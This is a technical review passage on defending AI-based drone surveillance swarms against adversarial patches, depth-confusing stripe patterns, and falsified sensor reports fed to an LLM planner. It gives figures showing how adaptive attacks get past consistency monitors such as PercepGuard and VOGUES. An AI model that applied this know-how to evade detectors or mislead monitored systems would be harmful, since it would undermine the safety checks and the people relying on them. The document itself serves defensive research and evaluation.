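Research on defences for aerial cameras has developed slowly. Chen and Chu wrote in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* (2024) that there was still little comprehensive analysis of the problem. Woo and Lee tested patches on car roofs and recommended that adversarial training for aerial detectors include patches in realistic places, instead of relying only on changes to individual pixels.

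A lack of labelled images makes it difficult to defend the vision model itself. Wang, Lau and colleagues (*ARMOR*, 2026) had fewer than 1,000 training images per site, because each site has its own camera height, angle and light. They tried to fine-tune a car detector with adversarial training, but the training was unstable and the detector performed badly even without an attack.

Their alternative trains the detector without computing any attacks. It first fine-tunes the detector on ordinary pictures. It then blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes around the cars and puts a patch of random coloured pixels on each car, so that the network learns to recognise cars by the parts that remain visible. After this phase the detector resisted attacks much better but reported many cars that weren't there, apparently because it had learned that anything not black was a car. A last phase mixes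 the original backgrounds back in and removes most of these errors.

The main test used pictures of a side street from a fixed camera high above it. The table gives the detector's average confidence that a car is present when the car has a computed patch on its roof. A confidence above 0.50 normally counts as a detection. The last two columns cover patches designed for the original network, by an attacker who didn't know about the defence, and patches designed for the fine-tuned or hardened network itself.

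| Camera and detector | No patch | Patch made without knowing the defence | Patch made with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Fixed camera, ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Moving drone, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Moving drone, ARMOR | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The drone results come from flights over a crowded car park and suggest that the method copes with a moving background. But these averages don't measure how many cars the detector misses. On the fixed camera, confidence averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the values followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of the cars would have fallen below the threshold.

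Wang and colleagues then tried other versions of the attack on the fixed-camera detector. The strongest started from a random pattern instead of an existing patch and lowered the average to 0.48, just under the threshold. An attacker with full access to the network could therefore probably hide many cars, though fewer than without the defence. They don't report the same attacks for the drone pictures, so the 0.71 may also be too optimistic.

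ARMOR kept its advantage when the patch was printed and placed on the roof, with an average confidence of 0.75 compared with 0.38 for the fine-tuned detector. The attacker in this test didn't know the defence. With motion blur, however, ARMOR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when there was no patch. In a test with palm-sized model cars driven by pull-back motors, its confidence without a patch was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for fine-tuning. With a patch, ARMOR's confidence was higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.23.

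ARMOR could be useful for the first stage of a system like *Eye in the Sky*, which detects people before classifying their behaviour. It would be harder to use for the classification, because whether behaviour is abnormal may depend on the surroundings, which ARMOR blacks out during part of the training. ARMOR also needs a box around every object, and datasets that label only whole videos don't have these boxes.

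### Voting over noisy copies

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the network's answer, whatever the attacker knows. Hidden gradients can't make the defence look stronger than it is, because the proof doesn't depend on test attacks.

One such defence is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. An attacker's small change to the image has little effect compared with the noise, so it can alter only a limited share of the answers.

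Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the network gives the most common answer with probability p_A, and no other answer has a probability above p_B. The vote then stays the same for every change whose L2 size is below

R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For p_A = 0.9 it gives 1.28, and for p_B = 0.1 it gives −1.28. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.25, the radius is

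R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

This is a small radius for a surveillance picture. The attack on the linear detector changes 150,528 values by half a brightness step each, a change with an L2 size of 0.76, which is more than twice the radius. Over a clip of 100 frames, the same half step adds up to 7.6. Unless the network's answers become more reliable, the radius doesn't grow as clips get longer, so the guarantee covers a smaller change per pixel.

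A printed patch is far outside the limit. At a height of 20 metres, the one-metre square from the earlier example covers about 202 pixels of the shrunken picture. If the patch changes each colour value by half the brightness range, the change has an L2 size of about 12.3, or 38 times the radius. With the same probabilities, a guarantee against it would need noise with a standard deviation of 9.6, almost ten times the range from black to white, which would make any picture unrecognisable.

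The experiments are consistent with this calculation. Wang and colleagues tested a version of randomised smoothing adapted to object detectors, and even a patch of random pixels lowered its average confidence to 0.46. Most of the other defences they compared stayed at roughly 0.78 or more. This doesn't contradict the proof, which doesn't cover changes that large.

The computer also has to estimate the probabilities by counting the network's answers. If the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, then p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. If it gives the same answer for all of 100,000 copies, the radius is 0.95, so a hundred times as much computing increases the radius by only about half.

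### Covering the patch

Masking defences suit printed patterns better, because they assume a limit on the patch's size but not on how strongly it changes the pixels. PatchCleanser, a method for image classifiers, moves a mask over the picture so that at least one position covers the patch completely. The network classifies the picture with the mask in each position. If all the answers agree, they match the answer the network gives with the patch covered.

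If the network's answers under the first mask disagree, PatchCleanser adds a second mask to each picture that produced a minority answer, again in every position. It accepts the minority answer only if the second mask never changes it. Suppose the network would recognise the unpatched scene correctly under every pair of masks. If a minority answer is wrong because the patch is still visible, the second mask will cover the patch in at least one position, the network will give the correct answer there, and PatchCleanser will reject the wrong one. If the first mask already covers the patch, the network will still give the correct answer wherever the second mask is placed.

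ObjectSeeker applies a similar idea to object detectors. It draws lines across the picture, covers each side of each line in turn, and collects the objects that the detector finds in the uncovered parts. If the patch lies entirely on one side of a line, the detector gets at least one view without it.

These guarantees exclude several things that matter to a swarm:

- The patch must stay within an assumed size, and there may be only a certain number of patches. Zheng and colleagues note that ObjectSeeker's computing cost rises exponentially with that number. Two people in patterned jackets would already make the calculation much harder.
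- The visible part of the scene must be enough for the right answer. If somebody wears the pattern, a mask that covers it also covers most of that person's body, and the network may no longer recognise a punch.
- ObjectSeeker's guarantee concerns hidden objects. It doesn't rule out a pattern that makes the detector report something that isn't there, so it offers no proof against false alarms.
- Both methods work on single pictures. In a video clip, the patch moves, so the mask would have to follow it or cover its whole path.

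A certified defence can also do worse than an uncertified one in an ordinary test. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, one patch per picture lowered YOLOv3's average precision for people to 32.2%. The certified defence ObjectSeeker raised it to 69.2%, and the uncertified defence PAD raised it to 86.6%. The attack wasn't adaptive, so PAD's score could fall under one that was. ObjectSeeker's score could fall too, because it was measured rather than guaranteed, and the proof may cover only some of the people in the pictures.

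### Whether a drone could run them

Adversarial training and ARMOR add computation only before the flight. A hardened network runs as fast as an ordinary network of the same size, so it doesn't need a more powerful onboard computer. Wang and colleagues also applied ARMOR to YOLOv11n, a 5-megabyte detector suited to low-power computers. With a roof patch computed for another network, the detector's average confidence was 0.68 after ARMOR, compared with 0.55 after ordinary fine-tuning.

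Certified defences run the network many times for every frame. The following table is based on a hypothetical drone computer that can process at most 30 frames a second when it runs the network once per frame.

| Defence | Runs per frame | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training or ARMOR | 1 | 0.03 seconds |
| PatchCleanser with 36 mask positions | At least 36 | At least 1.2 seconds |
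| ObjectSeeker with 30 lines in each direction | About 120 | About 4 seconds |
| Randomised smoothing with 1,000 copies | 1,000 | About 33 seconds |

Randomised smoothing would take more than 20 seconds to process a single frame, which is too slow for a fight that lasts 20 seconds. PatchCleanser could check about one frame a second as long as the network's answers agreed, but each disagreement would add another 36 runs of the network, and an attacker could cause disagreements to slow the checks.

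The runs are independent, so a server on the ground could divide them among many processors, but the swarm would then need a reliable video link. The owner could also calculate the guarantees on recorded footage before a flight, when speed doesn't matter. However, the guarantees cover the whole voting or masking procedure, so they don't apply if the drone then flies with the network alone.

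## Defences around the vision model

Hardened networks still fail against large changes to the input image, and certified defences need more computing power than a drone is likely to carry. An owner can also leave the detector as it is and check its input, its output or the drone's reaction. Such a check is easier to add to an existing product because the detector needs no retraining, but the attacker may be able to fool the check as well.

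The simplest defences clean up the picture before the network sees it, for example by blurring or compressing it. Xie and colleagues consider this ineffective against an attacker who includes the same processing in the simulation that computes the pattern. They mention one cleaning method made for trackers, but it targets small pixel changes and must compute gradients during the flight, which is probably too slow for a drone that follows somebody.

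### Checks for consistency

Other checks compare the network's output with something else that should agree with it. Xie and colleagues tested three such checks against their patterned umbrella, which makes a tracker draw too small a box and so brings the drone closer.

PercepGuard checks the shape and movement of the bounding box. A walking person usually produces a tall, narrow box that moves slowly. A small network receives the boxes from the last ten frames and predicts what kind of object produced them. If the drone is following a person and the network predicts anything other than "pedestrian", PercepGuard raises an alarm.

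VOGUES runs two more networks on the same picture, an object detector and a pose estimator that locates the joints. It raises an alarm if the tracker's box and the detector's box overlap by less than half, or if another network classifies the sequence of poses as implausible. The developers hadn't released the network that checks the poses, so Xie and colleagues trained their own version, which may perform differently.

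VisionGuard monitors the drone's motion instead of its camera images. It predicts the drone's next speed from its recent speeds and raises an alarm if the actual speed differs too much.

The group also computed adaptive patterns for PercepGuard and VOGUES. The pattern for PercepGuard had to produce a false box with human proportions. The pattern for VOGUES also had to mislead the object detector and make the pose estimator report the pose the person held just before opening the umbrella. The table gives the average alarm rates over four trackers.

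| What the camera sees | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| A person, no umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| A person with a harmless umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the check | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack that takes the check into account | 2.8% | 52.4% |

An owner who had tested PercepGuard only against the first attack would have expected it to catch most umbrellas, but it caught almost none with the adaptive pattern. The attacker lost little by adapting the pattern. With MixFormer, the tracker that the umbrella misled most often, the attack's success rate fell from 78.7% to 76.8% when the pattern also had to get past PercepGuard, and to 69.4% when it had to get past VOGUES. With one of the other trackers, the success rate rose.

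VOGUES kept more of its detection rate, apparently because a single pattern can't fool the object detector in every frame. But it reacts even more often to a harmless umbrella. Suppose that one umbrella in a hundred carries an attack pattern. If VOGUES raises an alarm, the chance that this umbrella is an attack is

0.01 × 0.524 / (0.01 × 0.524 + 0.99 × 0.663) ≈ 0.8%.

The alarm makes an attack slightly less likely than it was before. On a rainy day, an operator would soon switch VOGUES off.

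VisionGuard missed the attack at every threshold tested, including some at which ordinary tracking triggered false alarms. The evidence is thin, with only one attack and one ordinary flight, both simulated and about 13 seconds long. But the explanation is convincing. The umbrella draws the drone in smoothly, as if the person were walking away, so the drone's speed never looks abnormal.

The attacker in these tests knew both the tracker and the checks. Xie and colleagues added the patterns to recorded videos by computer and report no flight with an adaptive umbrella. A printed pattern that must fool three networks at once may lose more of its effect outdoors than one that must fool only the tracker.

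Consistency checks could be even harder to use in a swarm that looks for abnormal behaviour. They depend on people moving and looking normally, but somebody who falls, crawls or wrestles on the ground produces a wide bounding box and unusual poses. The check would then flag the video as a suspected attack on the model just when the detector is right to raise an alarm.

A defence may work better if it compares the camera with a measurement that no visual pattern can change. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) does this for robots that a neural network steers by camera. It compares the network's picture of the scene with the robot's own readings of its position, and assumes the attacker can't alter those readings.

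A drone could do something similar with its height and camera angle. If it flies 7 metres above flat ground and sees a person's feet 30 degrees below the horizon, the person is about 12 metres away horizontally. If the angle grows to 49 degrees, the distance has halved, however small the tracker's box is. Nobody seems to have tested this against the umbrella. The method would need a reliable view of where the person or the umbrella meets the ground, and it wouldn't help with a pattern that hides a fight without changing anybody's apparent distance.

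### A second model as a witness

*Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to check an action classifier. The classifier watches a video and gives each possible label, such as "dancing", a probability. CLIP measures how similar 32 frames of the same video are to each label, and the system converts the average similarities into a second set of probabilities. If the two sets differ too much, the system treats the video as an attack.

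The measure of disagreement is the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which simplifies to

α = ½ × Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the classifier's probability for label i and qᵢ is CLIP's. Suppose there are only two labels. If the classifier gives "dancing" 90% and CLIP gives it 80%, α is 0.04. If an attack has pushed the classifier to 90% while CLIP still gives "dancing" 20% and "fighting" 80%, α is 1.25. The owner sets the threshold from clean videos, for example at a value that 99% of them stay below.

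Mumcu and Yilmaz tested four attacks on four video classifiers, using clips of everyday actions from the Kinetics-400 dataset. The attackers had full access to the classifiers. An attacked video got a higher α than a clean one in 91.1% of pairs on average across the 16 combinations of attack and classifier, and in 83.7% for the worst combination. The better of two earlier methods averaged 64.5%.

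The average of 91.1% depends on treating the classifier's first choice as certain, which makes any disagreement with CLIP larger. With the classifier's original probabilities, the average was only 73.6%. Some attacks leave the classifier unsure of its wrong answer, so those probabilities don't differ much from CLIP's.

Speed is not a serious obstacle. An old graphics card handled 78 frames a second and a fast one 290, while six drones filming at 30 frames a second produce 180. False alarms are a bigger problem. If each drone sends a clip every ten seconds, six drones send 2,160 clips an hour. A threshold that flags 1% of clean clips would then raise about 22 false alarms an hour.

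None of these attacks tried to fool CLIP, so the study didn't test the method against an adaptive attack. Mumcu and Yilmaz concede that an attack that also fools the second model could succeed. The VOGUES test suggests this could happen, because its attacker fooled additional networks at least part of the time. Nafez and colleagues also reversed the rankings of VAD-CLIP, an anomaly detector built on CLIP.

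The attacker may not need access to the second model. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) used a public model to compute altered videos, then tried them on commercial models. With changes limited to 16 brightness steps, the videos succeeded in 48.8% of cases against Gemini 2.0 Flash and in 33.3% against GPT-5 mini. Another test targeted a detector whose developers had started from a public model and trained it further. Using only the public model, the attack cut the detector's score for finding when an action takes place from 53.17% to 3.05%.

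Mumcu and Yilmaz leave anomaly detection to later work, and extending their method to it isn't trivial. An anomaly detector gives one score, not a list of labels, so the owner would have to decide which descriptions count as abnormal. Even without an attack, the outputs of two models are most likely to differ on rare events. And if the detector already uses CLIP to extract features, a check with CLIP adds little, because one change to the picture could cause errors in both.

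### Thermal cameras, radar and depth

A printed pattern works through colour and brightness, so a different kind of sensor may not register it. In a thermal image, a patterned jacket looks much like a plain one of the same material and temperature. But an umbrella hides body heat as well as the body, and an attacker who can edit the video stream can also attack a thermal detector, as van Lier and colleagues did.

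Radar measures distance and speed directly, and printed patterns do not affect it. A drone could use it to detect that the person with the umbrella is 6 metres away when the vision model estimates 12. Radar would be much less useful for distinguishing a punch from a wave, so it is better suited to checking the drone's approach than the anomaly score. It also adds weight and uses power.

Many drones and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, two lenses side by side. Software looks for each detail of the left picture in the right one and measures how far it has shifted. The distance is

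Z = f × B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 700 and B = 0.12 metres, an object 7 metres away shifts by 12 pixels.

Regular stripes can confuse this search because the stripes look alike. If they repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8, 12 and 16 pixels all look like good matches. These shifts correspond to 10.5, 7 and 5.25 metres, and the software may pick the wrong one.

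In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple visual patterns to control the estimated distance of real obstacles, without any machine learning. With one commercial stereo camera, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested two traditional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo pictures with a laser scanner. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the same basic weakness appeared across the various sensors, algorithms and AI models.

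In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. Projecting it for half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in the driving software of the vehicle behind. According to the university's account, fences and other regular objects can cause the error without an attacker, and drones could swerve or collide for the same reason. The tests were on cars, and neither account describes a drone flight.

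Only some striped patterns work. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that a patch with a simply repeated pattern barely changed the estimated distance, from 7 metres to 7.1. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample and calibrate their pictures, so an attacker may have to match the stripe spacing to the camera. This would still require far less knowledge than an attack that depends on the network's weights.

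*DoubleStar* (2021) had already misled stereo cameras with light. Two projected light sources look like one object seen from two positions, so the software reports a nearby obstacle that doesn't exist. Xie and colleagues take 6 metres as the range of this attack, and their umbrella sometimes drew a commercial drone that close. An attacker could therefore exploit one sensor to bring a drone within range of an attack on another.

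Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and developed their own. Their defence for the traditional algorithms detects when several matches are about equally good and avoids choosing a wrong one. They also changed the neural networks themselves. Their summary gives no figures for how well the changes work.

A depth camera could help a swarm, because an attacker hiding a fight would have to manipulate both the colour image and the depth estimate at once. But stripes can cause wrong readings in some depth cameras, and keeping the vision network secret does not prevent this. If the drones use depth to avoid collisions, the attacker may also be able to make them move away from a scene without attacking the anomaly detector.

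### What the swarm does after a warning

A warning that something is wrong with the input helps only if the swarm responds sensibly. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the response matters, using a simulation of three drones that collect data from 20 sensors on the ground. A language model decides where each drone goes after reading reports on how much data is waiting at each sensor, how much energy the sensor has left and how good its radio link is.

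The attacker changes the numbers in the sensors' reports on their way to the language model, so that unimportant sensors look urgent and urgent ones don't. The attack involves no images and doesn't change the model's weights. The table gives the average number of data packets lost to full memories and failed transmissions over 30 runs under this attack.

| Defence | Packets lost | Share of decisions that exactly matched the attacker's plan |
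|---|---|---|
| None, and no attack | 40 | – |
| None | 125 | 6.6% |
| Check that reports are genuine | 224 | 0.1% |
| The same check, with a simple scheduler as a fallback | 89 | 0.2% |
| Safety check on the drones' schedule | 93 | 6.9% |

The check on the reports caught every altered one and left the attacker with almost no control, but losses rose by 79%. The system replaced each rejected report with the last one it had accepted, and because the attack never stopped, the language model kept planning with increasingly outdated numbers. A second detector, meant for an attacker who had taken over the software that writes the reports, compared the reports with what the drones' positions and earlier visits would predict. It raised losses by 74% for the same reason.

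The safety check redirected a drone to any sensor that had gone too long without a visit, without checking whether the reports were true. This removed 37.5% of the losses the attack added, even though the check detected no attack. The fallback scheduler did slightly better. It sent drones to reachable sensors according to how long each had waited and how much data it held in the last trusted report.

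Homaei and colleagues tested only one way of replacing a rejected report, and they say their result doesn't apply to detection in general. A better method might make the detectors worthwhile. They also didn't run the fallback scheduler for a full mission without an attack, so how much it hinders a normal mission is unknown.

Unlike PercepGuard and VOGUES, their detectors could calculate the expected strength of a radio signal from the distance between drone and sensor, because the swarm knows both positions. An attacker aware of the checks could therefore distort the reported signal loss by only about 2% without detection. In those tests, with all the defences active, losses stayed within 8% of their normal level. No formula predicts what an innocent person's jacket should look like, so a check on images has to tolerate much more variation.

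A camera swarm's software must decide what to do when a check flags a drone's video. If it discards the video and keeps the last anomaly score, which was probably low, an attacker can hide a fight by setting off the check. If it treats every warning as an event, anyone can summon the drones by setting off the check, for example with an umbrella. It would usually be better to look again, from another side or with a thermal camera, and to show the operator the original video in the meantime.

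Some rules, like the safety check in the simulation, limit the damage from an attack without detecting it. An owner could require that a drone passes every street at least once every five minutes, whatever the scores are, and that no more than two of six drones follow the same alarm. A staged event could then draw away at most a third of the swarm. A minimum distance from people, measured by radar, would stop an attacker from using an umbrella to lure a drone within reach. However, two drones may lose a suspect whom six would have kept in view.

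### A person who confirms the alarm

Many owners would have a person check the video before anyone acts on an alarm. This is a good defence against false alarms, because faint pixel changes that mislead a network hardly affect a human viewer, who can also see that a printed pattern is only a pattern.

It also lets the owner raise the alarm on a single drone's report. In the invented example of five drones, this gave about six false alarms an hour, which an operator could dismiss in three minutes at 30 seconds each. But the operator can check at most 120 alarms an hour, so an attacker who stages enough of them can still delay the response to a real one.

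The owner could look for events hidden from the model by having somebody watch a random sample of clips that raised no alarm. Operator confirmation cannot catch these events, because the operator never receives the clips. With six drones and ten-second clips, a 2% sample takes about seven minutes to watch per hour of flight. If a hidden fight fills two clips from one drone, the sample has only a 4% chance of including either clip. Over 50 such fights, the chance of finding at least one is about 87%, so sampling could reveal that an attacker has a pattern that fools the model, but only after many failures.

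### Independent tests

An owner who tests a defence alone may overlook attacks that an outsider would try. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* page explains that nobody has practically demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that laboratory researchers usually control the data and have access to the model. The programme is to last 24 months, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for one participant.

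The plans are relevant to several open questions about swarms. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will attack ground vehicles and drones with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. Comparing the results would show how much knowing the model helps an attacker outside a laboratory. The drones carry colour and thermal cameras, and the team has to consider several sensors at once. It may combine printed patterns with hacking and radio interference. DARPA will judge the attacks partly by how they affect the decisions of a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and can step in.

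SABER is less useful for a police force that wants to buy a surveillance swarm. The exercises assume vehicles that operate independently, although DARPA may allow an experiment with swarms. The programme does not cover improving the defences, beyond giving feedback to the defending team. Participants need a security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication, so other owners may never see the results.

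A civilian owner could copy the method on a small scale, with actors staging fights and a team attacking the whole system, including the operator. The owner should count the fights that nobody noticed and the time the drones spent on false alarms.

### Legal duties

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause mistakes, explicitly including adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation budget or maximum rate of missed events, so makers have some freedom to decide what is appropriate. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems and that they remain aware of the temptation to trust the output too much.

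These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Whether a surveillance swarm counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The list of high-risk systems includes those that authorities use to detect people in border control, so a border swarm would probably qualify. It also covers several police uses and the remote identification of people by their bodies or faces. A swarm that only reports fights, without identifying anyone, may not be on the list.

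The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could therefore fly a swarm that its maker had not tested under Article 15. The exclusion would not cover a police force that used the same model for border control.
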